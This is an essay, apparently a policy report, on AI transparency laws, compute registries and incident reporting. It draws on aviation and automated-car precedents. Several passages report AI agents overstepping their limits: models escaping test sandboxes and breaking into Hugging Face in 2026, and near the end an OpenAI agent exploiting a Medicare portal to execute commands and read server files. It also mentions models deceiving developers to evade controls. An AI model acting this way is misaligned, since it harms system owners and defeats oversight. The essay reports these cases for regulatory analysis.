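Critics often complain about the cost of reporting laws. Perault and Ramaswamy, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that state AI bills like those in California and New York impose complex, costly procedures whose burdens reach far beyond the state and outweigh the local benefits. But a large developer that already writes frameworks and model cards pays little extra to file them. The safeguards themselves are the serious expense. After the July break-in, OpenAI said that tighter security for training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026). A law that only requires a company to describe its security does not impose that cost, though the law California may pass next could.

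In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Fortune quoted the head of an AI control company as saying that rivals might struggle to afford what OpenAI was proposing. OpenAI had already paid for the safeguards, so a rule requiring them would cost its competitors more. S.C. Johnson Wax was in much the same position when it gave up chlorofluorocarbons. For officials, OpenAI's support is good evidence that the safeguards are feasible, but weaker evidence that they are the right ones.

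SB 53 protects small firms by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That leaves out a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing, however capable its models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would address this by counting a developer with $50 million in revenue as large if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.

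Companies also worry about secrecy, with some reason. A summary of what an unreleased model can do would interest rivals and foreign spies, and every office that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. California restricts access to the filings, exempts them from public records requests and lets companies redact what they publish. xAI still sued to block AB 2013 just before it took effect, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. A company can state the kind of data it used or the result of a test without revealing its training methods, so the secrecy argument is much stronger against disclosing full technical files than against disclosing summaries. It is weaker still against sending full files to a regulator in confidence, as the EU's code asks.

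The third complaint is about duplicate rules. The Trump administration has warned of 50 different regulatory regimes, which would be hardest on start-ups, as UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports. OpenAI also wants a harmonised framework, aimed at the most severe risks. The three states have partly answered this by letting a company follow an equivalent federal rule in place of theirs. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits, according to Morrison Foerster. But no qualifying federal rule exists yet, so these provisions have no effect. For now, a company can publish one framework on its website for all three states, as long as their requirements stay similar. Compliance would become expensive if each state began to define models, risks and incidents differently, but New York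 copied California's wording, which makes that less likely.

### Reporting how AI builds AI

None of these laws directly requires a company to report how much of its research its own models are doing. Ziosi and colleagues say California will have to address this gap because such research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of designing its successors. A company whose AI did this could advance much faster than outsiders expected, and a transparency report released with the finished model would come too late to warn anyone.

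In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed that the federal government regularly receive confidential information about the models AI companies use internally and how those companies automate their research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the proposal in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was working out how the government should deal with AI developers. The task force would be an obvious reader for such reports.

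The value of the reports would depend on what they measure. The share of a company's code that AI writes is easy to count, but even if that share is high, people might still choose every experiment and interpret the results. More revealing measures would be the length of the research tasks that models can finish unaided, the amount of computing power that goes to experiments AI designed, and whether progress is speeding up for a given amount of computing. Companies could calculate each of these in several ways, so the government would have to define them before the first report came in. Clearer definitions would also make it harder for a company to choose the least alarming figure.

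Officials would also need to decide in advance how they would respond to a worrying number. California's November recommendations come closer to this than the federal proposal, since they combine transparency about automated research with a power to cap it. Officials would have to coordinate the two closely, because a quarterly report could be months out of date by the time they wanted to use the cap.

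## What could a registry of computing power reveal?

The reports that AI companies file are mostly their own accounts of their models. Computing power, or compute, is easier for outsiders to check. A company can copy a model or a dataset at almost no cost, but it has to buy or rent every chip and house the chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Outsiders also have few firms to track, since Nvidia designs most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only a small number of organisations run clusters big enough to train a frontier model.

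*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) outlines a register built on this supply chain. Each chip would get a unique identifier at the factory, and makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so officials could add up how much compute each owner held. It would be very hard to evade the register by making untraced "ghost chips", because very few companies can make chips close to the state of the art. Chips sold before the register opened and unreported resales would be bigger gaps.

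As of December 2026, no government publicly runs a registry of AI chips or AI computing power. But governments have listed, or tried to list, AI models, cloud customers and data centres, and those attempts are the best evidence of how a compute registry would turn out.

### What a government could list

Proposals for registering compute differ in what they would list, and so in what officials could learn from them.

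| What the register lists | Who would report | What officials could learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers, sellers and owners | How many advanced chips each owner has, and where | What the chips are doing |
| Data centres or clusters | Operators of the sites | The size and location of each site | Who is using it, and for what |
| Cloud customers | Companies that rent out computing | Who is renting a lot of it | Developers that own their machines |
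| Training runs | AI developers | That a large model is on the way | Models trained below the threshold |
| Finished models or algorithms | Developers or service providers | What is on offer and who is responsible for it | Models still in training or kept in-house, unless the rule covers them |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates simple registers of chips and data centres as highly feasible within a year. Checking the entries is harder. Some international proposals rely on chips that can measure and prove how they have been used, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this technology does not yet exist in a form governments could depend on.

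Officials could compare a registry of chips with companies' declarations of large training runs. If a company owned 100,000 advanced chips and had declared no large training run for a year, officials would have a reason to ask what the chips were for. There might be an innocent explanation, since companies also use chips to serve customers.

### How many chips a frontier model needs

To turn a training threshold into a number of chips, an official needs to know how fast each chip is, how much of that speed the company achieves, and how long training lasts.

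A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 37,000 chips running for 90 days if each averaged 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is 35% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. The 35% is an assumption that allows for the time chips spend waiting for data. At that rate, each chip would do about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

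Such a run would be hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* equates one megawatt (MW) of power with about 1,000 H100s, which would put the site at 37 MW. The rest of the servers and the cooling probably bring the total nearer to 50 MW.

A company needs half as many chips if it can wait 180 days or if its chips are twice as fast, which makes it difficult to choose a threshold for clusters. Under President Biden's 2023 order, companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second with very fast connections between its machines, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Reaching that threshold would take 100,000 of the chips in this example, which could finish the run in 33 days. The company would not have had to report the 37,000-chip cluster, but it would still have had to report the training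 run. *Governing Through the Cloud* says the threshold would miss some clusters able to train frontier models but should help officials identify the main companies.

### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two keeps changing as developers find ways to get the same performance from less training. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, then 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the following two years. By then it would be below both California's threshold and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and training it in 90 days would take fewer than 1,400 chips instead of 37,000.

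A developer can also spread training over several sites. The company would still have to declare the run, because the total amount of computation stays the same, but a register of large data centres might not reveal it. Four sites with about 9,200 chips each would use perhaps 12 MW apiece. Officials with a list of every site over 1 MW would see all four but not know that they were working together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that spreading the work suits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, because the machines need to exchange updates less often.

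The biggest gap may be in inference, which means running a model after it is trained. A model often does better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, or about 370 chips running for 90 days, if the model does much more work for each answer. The paper compares existing threshold laws and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. It also lists other ways to stay below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. California's law closes some of that gap by counting the developer's later changes along with the original training.

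*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model trained on 10²⁶ operations that uses 10¹⁵ for each answer would score 26 + 15 = 41, the same as a model trained on 10²⁴ that uses 10¹⁷ for each answer (24 + 17). However, a developer can register its training compute once, while whoever runs the model decides how much inference compute to use and can change it for every question.

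A government can move its threshold, and the EU expects to. The recitals of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, call for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding benchmarks of what models can do. But whether to raise or lower it isn't obvious. As leading companies use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it. Dangerous capabilities also become possible with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, so no single threshold can solve both problems.

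A register of chips or data centres lists the same machines whether their owner uses them for training or inference. But it does not show improvements in algorithms, which let a developer do more with the chips it already has.

### Lists of models in Europe and China

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. The provider can argue that its model should not be classified this way. Companies reserve chips well before training starts, so they usually know early that a model will meet the threshold, and a notification can arrive while the model is still in training.

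Public figures for how many notifications the European Commission has received are hard to find. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current, though the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this subject to the protection of trade secrets. The main benefit so far seems to be that officials know whom to talk to. The Commission said its AI Office had been receiving information from providers for about a year before it could enforce the rules.

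China's registry covers algorithms and AI services, not computing power. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They describe the algorithm and its purpose, and assess its risks themselves. The regulator published its first list that August, with 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The public entries were short and general, but officials received much more detail.

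In August 2023, China added a second filing duty, for generative AI services offered to the public. Companies must test their models, largely for politically forbidden content. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that the authorities want refused. By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 services. It therefore knows who offers generative AI in China and how well each service follows its content rules. But companies do not have to file models they use only for research, so a very capable model could stay off the list until its developer offered it to the public.

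In practice, the Chinese filing also works as a licence. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until the end of August, after the authorities had cleared it.

### Lists of cloud customers

A developer can train a model without owning chips by renting them from a cloud company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that used their services to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The checks would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. Banks have made similar checks on their customers for decades.

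The identity checks still had a legal basis after President Trump repealed Biden's order, because they also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. But no final rule seems to have followed, so the government learned nothing from customer records, only what companies said in their comments on the proposal.

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it would notice someone renting 37,000 of them for three months. It may not be able to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one, especially if it has promised not to look at the customer's data. A customer that wanted to avoid attention could rent 9,000 chips from each of four companies, and only a government that received reports from all four could see the total. That is a reason to have the companies report to an agency instead of only keeping records. But officials would then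 see a lot of ordinary business, most of it from customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

### Lists of data centres

Europe has the most experience with this kind of register. Since 2024, operators of data centres that draw more than 500 kilowatts have had to send figures on energy, water and efficiency to an EU database. By the 1,000-chips-per-megawatt rule, the smallest of these sites could hold about 500 H100s, far fewer than a frontier model needs, so the threshold includes every site that matters for frontier AI. But the EU designed the database to measure efficiency, and it does not count AI chips.

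About 770 facilities reported in the first round, around 36% of those that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The 87% in that title covers only the sites that reported, and operators with good figures may have been more willing to send them. In the Netherlands, the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, counted 80 published reports about three months after the deadline, while outside estimates of the number of Dutch data centres were 128 and 296. Even operators who wanted to comply often had insufficient or inaccurate data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

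The Commission is using the data anyway. In 2026 it drafted a regulation that would give data centres electronic labels based on their entries in the database. It described the labels as the second step towards a rating scheme, after the database itself (European Commission, 2026). It has also paid for a study of minimum performance standards. The first round gave officials a poor picture of the industry, but it showed them that operators were not measuring what the rules assumed they measured.

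The United States has never measured its data centres' energy use directly. The main estimates come from models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses one based on equipment shipments and projects that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, with a possible range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

The Energy Information Administration had to abandon its emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners in 2024, and it has moved more slowly with data centres. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot studies in three regions, where it had identified 196 companies running data centres, and asked about electricity use, cooling and servers. It told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that it was using the pilots to learn which questions would produce good data, and that it planned a mandatory national survey afterwards. The swaps regulator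 did not run pilots first, and had problems for years as a result.

On 27 November the agency proposed the national survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data centre with at least 1 MW of computing equipment and start in 2027. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year, taking about nine hours each. Comments are open until 26 January. The agency does not say in its notice whether answering will be compulsory, but Congress may settle part of that question. According to the Taiwanese news story *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from 商傳媒, Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would add computing sites to one of the agency's existing energy forms.

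Electricity grid regulators are developing the nearest thing to a compute registry. Data centres can disconnect all at once when the voltage dips, and the sudden loss of demand can destabilise the grid. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from the federal energy regulator, cites several such disturbances. It directs NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, to draw up criteria by the end of 2026 for registering the owners and operators of large computing sites.

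NERC first suggested registering sites of 20 MW or more, then raised the threshold to 50 MW in August. Its definition of these sites names AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) gives the figures behind the choice of threshold. NERC expects US data centres to draw about 79,500 MW by the end of 2027. A 50 MW threshold would cover 86% of that, and a 75 MW threshold would cover 80%. NERC based these figures on its own questionnaires and a commercial database of data centre locations.

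In October, NERC's board and federal regulators still had to approve the plan (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, and Brinckman expected approval early in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

The grid register will show where the largest computing sites are and who runs them, but not how many AI chips they hold or who is using them. It will also exclude off-grid sites that generate their own electricity. The 37,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would be so close to the threshold that its cooling efficiency might determine whether it had to register.

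### Is a compute registry worth having?

Supporters argue that a registry would be cheap and would burden very few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year each. The American survey supports the claim about cost, since its 1,400 respondents would together spend about $1.2 million a year, less than the price of 50 advanced chips. But most European operators did not report, despite the low cost. A register of the ten or twenty largest AI developers would be easier to enforce, because officials could phone any that had not filed.

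A register of computing sites would give governments much earlier warning than a register of training runs. Governments used to learn about new models when companies announced them or chose to give notice, and the EU's duty to notify can bring that forward by weeks or months. Chip orders and grid connections can come a year or more before training begins. But from a register of sites, officials would learn only that somebody could train a large model, not whether the model would be dangerous. Even a complete list of clusters in the summer of 2026 would not have warned them that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would get out of their test environments.

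Compute is therefore a poor proxy for risk, but this matters more for some uses of a registry than for others. A government that exempts every model below a compute threshold from safety rules will miss a larger number of dangerous models each year. If it uses compute only to decide whom to question first, it can tolerate some mistakes, provided it has other ways to hear about small developers. France's nanomaterials register was full of errors but still gave officials a usable national total.

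A list of who has which chips and where would also be useful to spies, thieves and saboteurs, and rivals could use it to work out a company's plans. *AI Model Registries* (2024) predicts that companies will resist registration partly for that reason. The locations of large data centres are no longer very secret, though, since NERC could buy a database of them. The number and type of chips at each site and the names of the customers are much more sensitive. An agency could keep those details confidential and publish only totals, as the Energy Information Administration plans to do.

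Critics who see registration as a first step towards licensing have a good deal of evidence. China's filing is already effectively a licence, and the EU's energy database is leading to labels and perhaps to minimum standards. NERC wants to register computing sites so that it can impose duties on them. Some advocates of compute registers openly want more than a list. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let governments use the data to deny licences to exporters whose reports look suspicious. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving access to the newest chips only to developers who accept oversight, so that only they could train potentially risky models.

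Some of these decisions may be good, though. Lawmakers who want to rule out licensing could restrict how an agency uses the register. The American survey will have such a restriction, because the law that protects its answers allows the government to use them only for statistics. The drawback is that an official who noticed something alarming in one company's answers could not pass it to a regulator who could act on it.

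## What do incident reports teach regulators, and what do they miss?

Officials learned of the AI break-ins of summer 2026 only afterwards, from the companies and from the organisations whose systems the models had entered. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and cars have long relied on reports like these. Unlike a study order or a fixed form, a single incident report can reveal a kind of failure officials had never imagined. Reports are much less useful for estimating how often things fail, because officials don't know how many failures went unreported.

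### Designing a reporting scheme

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine incident reporting schemes in safety-critical industries and lists the policy goal among the choices a government has to make. A government that mainly wants to punish wrongdoing will design a different scheme from one that mainly wants to learn from mistakes.

A regulator that collects incident reports has to decide which events count. If the threshold is low, staff may be overwhelmed by trivial reports, and if it is high, they may receive no reports until someone dies. Near misses are valuable because they happen far more often than disasters and frequently have the same causes. They are also harder to define than crashes, since two pilots may disagree about whether their planes came too close.

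Companies are the obvious source of incident reports, but users, staff and victims see things that companies miss or would rather not mention. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, therefore favours combining several reporting channels. When CSET surveyed existing efforts, it found only two organisations actively collecting reports of AI incidents from the public.

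A short deadline gives officials a chance to limit the damage, but in the first few hours a company may not know what went wrong. Many schemes ask for a brief report at once and a fuller one later.

People who expect to be punished for an incident keep quiet about it, but a blanket amnesty would excuse recklessness. Full anonymity makes it hard for officials to ask follow-up questions, so some schemes collect the reporter's name and delete it once those questions are answered. Officials must also decide who else can read the report. Publishing it lets others avoid the same mistake, but may embarrass the reporter or show an attacker where a system is weak.

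### Forty reports each

Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of harm in a year about each of two AI systems, A and B. If people used A a million times and B ten million times, A had 40 reports per million uses and B had 4, so A looks ten times as dangerous. Without the number of uses, known as the denominator, the two systems would have looked equally safe.

Suppose A's maker monitors it automatically and reports 80% of harmful events, while B's maker relies on customers to complain, and only 2% of them do.

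| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 40 |
| Uses | 1 million | 10 million |
| Reports per million uses | 40 | 4 |
| Share of harmful events reported | 80% | 2% |
| Actual harmful events | 50 | 2,000 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 50 | 200 |

Product B is now four times as dangerous as product A. A regulator that relied only on the reports would target A, even though A is safer and its maker was more honest.

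The regulator rarely knows what share of harmful events gets reported, but it can still draw some conclusions. If the reports are genuine and no two describe the same event, each system caused at least 40 harmful events. That gives a minimum rate of 40 per million uses for A and 4 for B, but the reports don't set a maximum for either. A has ten times as many reports per use, so it is more dangerous than B unless its harmful events are at least ten times as likely to be reported. If 80% of A's harmful events were reported and 8% of B's, for example, the two would be equally dangerous. Officials who know roughly how each company finds out about harm can often judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

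In this example, the unit of use matters more than chance. A system that averages 40 reports a year will usually produce between about 28 and 52, so chance could explain a rise from 40 to 48 but not a tenfold difference. But if one use of A is a ten-second answer and one use of B is a ten-hour task, reports per use are a poor guide to which is safer.

Officials can make some decisions without knowing the incident rate. One well-documented report can be enough to show that a defect exists and how to fix it. Officials need the rate to know whether a product is getting safer, or whether it is safer than what it replaces.

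### Aviation: leniency in return for candour

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators discovered that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

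The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send NASA an account of anything that seemed unsafe. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details and mail back the slip with the reporter's name on it, stamped with the date. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one.

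If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule during the reported event, the pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by showing the slip as proof of the report. The pilot must have sent the report within ten days, broken the rule unintentionally and had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so it applies mainly to near misses, which the FAA would otherwise struggle to hear about. Investigators can still deal with crashes in the usual way.

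When a report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly lit runway, NASA alerts the FAA or the airport but cannot make them act. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database so pilots can learn from each other's mistakes.

The effect on FAA rules is harder to trace, because accidents often revealed the same problems. An early analysis of the reports found that crews missed altitudes and instructions while doing paperwork, making announcements or talking to cabin staff. In 1981 the FAA banned non-essential tasks and conversation during take-off, landing and most flying below 10,000 feet. The reports probably strengthened the case for that rule, but a 1974 crash at Charlotte, in which the pilots had been chatting on their approach, had already drawn attention to the danger. NASA researchers also used the reports to study how crews fail to share information.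 Their work contributed to crew resource management, a kind of teamwork training that US airlines took up in the 1980s and the FAA later made compulsory.

NASA warns that its totals are only a minimum, for the reasons in the invented example. Charles Billings, who helped to design the system, later told people planning similar schemes in medicine that counting incidents was a waste of time. Reporting is voluntary, so nobody knows what population the reports come from. He thought the value lay in what people wrote, and that analysts lose too much when they reduce each account to a category.

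Officials can also fail to act on good data. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then examined existing records for October 2021 to December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other, or about one for every 62 of the 944,179 commercial flights in that period. Regulators already had the data on both close encounters and total flights, but they closed the helicopter route only after the collision.

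### Automated cars: compulsory crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required reports rather than encouraging them with leniency. In June 2021 it ordered 108 carmakers and technology companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, or automated driving systems, which do all the driving. NHTSA used its existing power to demand information about possible defects, so it did not need a new law or a settled view of how an automated car should drive.

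A company had to report a crash if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. It had to file a first report within a day of learning about the crash and an update ten days later. For automated driving systems, companies also had to send monthly reports of minor crashes.

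The agency published its first figures in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them from Tesla and 90 from Honda. Tesla then had about 830,000 cars with such systems on US roads, and Honda had about 6 million. Tesla therefore had 33 reports per 100,000 cars, about 22 times Honda's rate of 1.5.

The real ratio was almost certainly smaller. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while Honda depended largely on what customers told it. Tesla drivers may also have used their system for more of each journey, which a count of cars doesn't capture. NHTSA warned readers not to use the figures to compare manufacturers.

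The reports were much more useful for finding particular defects. NHTSA was already investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. It drew on the new reports as the inquiry grew, and had reviewed 956 crashes by 2024. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the checks that drivers were paying attention. In 2024 the agency opened an investigation into Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, after learning of 22 incidents that included low-speed collisions with gates and chains. Waymo later recalled the software in 1,212 cars. Nobody was hurt in the gate and chain collisions, so a scheme limited to injuries would have missed them.

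Investigators also had to check what companies told them. In October 2023, a car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and later a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. In August 2025, NHTSA began looking into why Tesla had submitted some reports months late.

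The Transportation Department loosened the order in June 2025 to remove what it called unnecessary requirements. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they can leave out minor crashes of fully automated cars that cause less than $1,000 of damage. Five days is still fast, and the extra time may help a careful company send a better first report. The damage threshold loses more information, because it could exclude some minor collisions like those that revealed Waymo's problem with chains. Companies can also keep the written account of a crash confidential, as Tesla has routinely done, which leaves outsiders with the date, the place and a few checkbox answers.

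The order does not require companies to report mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates only when they get mileage elsewhere. Some companies publish it, and California requires companies testing automated cars to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. In 2025, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

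Differences in reporting also make it hard to compare robotaxis with human drivers. A robotaxi company reports nearly every collision, however minor, but the US government estimates that police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes and more than half of crashes that only damage property. Using police records without adjusting for this makes human drivers look safer than they are.

### Counting AI incidents from the news

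No government has comparable data for most other kinds of AI. The best-known public collections depend on news coverage. Volunteers and editors enter cases in the AI Incident Database, mostly from press articles. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs an incidents monitor that gathers and classifies news stories automatically.

Incidents can take months to appear in a public database. In March 2025, someone working for a government agency in New South Wales put the details of people applying for a flood recovery scheme into ChatGPT. The agency did not tell the public until October, so the AI Incident Database could not record the incident before then.

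In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the AI Incident Database misses. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports. They compared its 75 incidents involving automated vehicles with California's mandatory collision reports. From 2019 to early 2025 the database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

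They then used each series separately to classify every month by how the risk was developing, for example as rapidly expanding or as common but under control. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

This comparison is a little harsh, because the state counts every scrape, while reporters choose the collisions that seem important. The database is a better source on which crashes alarmed the public, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it about whether robotaxis were becoming more dangerous. When Abraham and colleagues divided the database's incidents by miles driven, the rate appeared to fall while the raw number stayed level, but the fall was small enough to be chance.

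Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people, are harder still, because nobody knows how many are made and there is no equivalent of miles driven. As a rough substitute, Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting for that and for public interest, they dated the turning point to March 2022, a year before reported incidents surged. The result depends heavily on whether the software's popularity tracks its use.

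Readers can easily mistake a collection of incident reports for a measurement of how common the incidents are. According to Abraham and colleagues, the AI Incident Database published a blog post in 2026 calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian described the post in a headline as a study that had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

The press can still alert officials to things they should look into. Because they already knew the industry, Abraham and colleagues could tell from the database alone when Waymo's cars first appeared in California and when Cruise started and stopped deploying its own there.

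### What California and Europe require

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, but the office is only required to review the developers' reports.

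The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadlines. The law covers catastrophic harm, as well as theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to bring it out.

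According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the exclusion is for tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Officials could have asked whether the models deceived the company while escaping, but they decided that the case fell below the threshold.

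SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, would probably have covered it. The bill would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, events that increased the risk of severe harm, including a model acting without a user's request. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener considers the veto a mistake. New York's law also sets a 72-hour deadline.

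The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. For several kinds of event, the reporting period begins earlier under the code than under California's law, and the code covers some events that California's law does not.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
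|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if the harm is catastrophic or someone is killed or injured | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Only if the harm is catastrophic or someone is killed or injured | 5 days |
| Death | 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Injuries only, unless the harm is catastrophic | 15 days |

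A company that signs the code must also send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Act sets similar deadlines for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, who report to national authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for those systems until December 2027 or later. The EU's broader definition may still not cover the break-ins of 2026, because it is unclear whether the Act applies to models under test.

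Neither scheme has yet produced anything the public can read. Cal OES gives no count of incidents on its reporting page, and the European Commission does not appear to have published one. California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will give only aggregated information, and CalMatters (2025) notes that companies may redact what they treat as trade secrets even in reports to legislators. A total near zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the models are safe, the reporting threshold is too high, or companies are not looking for incidents.

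Companies share some of this information with each other. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The agreement may help them fix problems quickly, but it covers only members and gives regulators no right to see what they share. NASA, by contrast, publishes its aviation reports so that anyone can learn from them.

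### The Medicare portal

The most consequential AI incident report so far went to the wrong inbox. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent, without the full safeguards of its public products, to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

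The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page. It read parts of the internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the data it reached were aggregated and had since become public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

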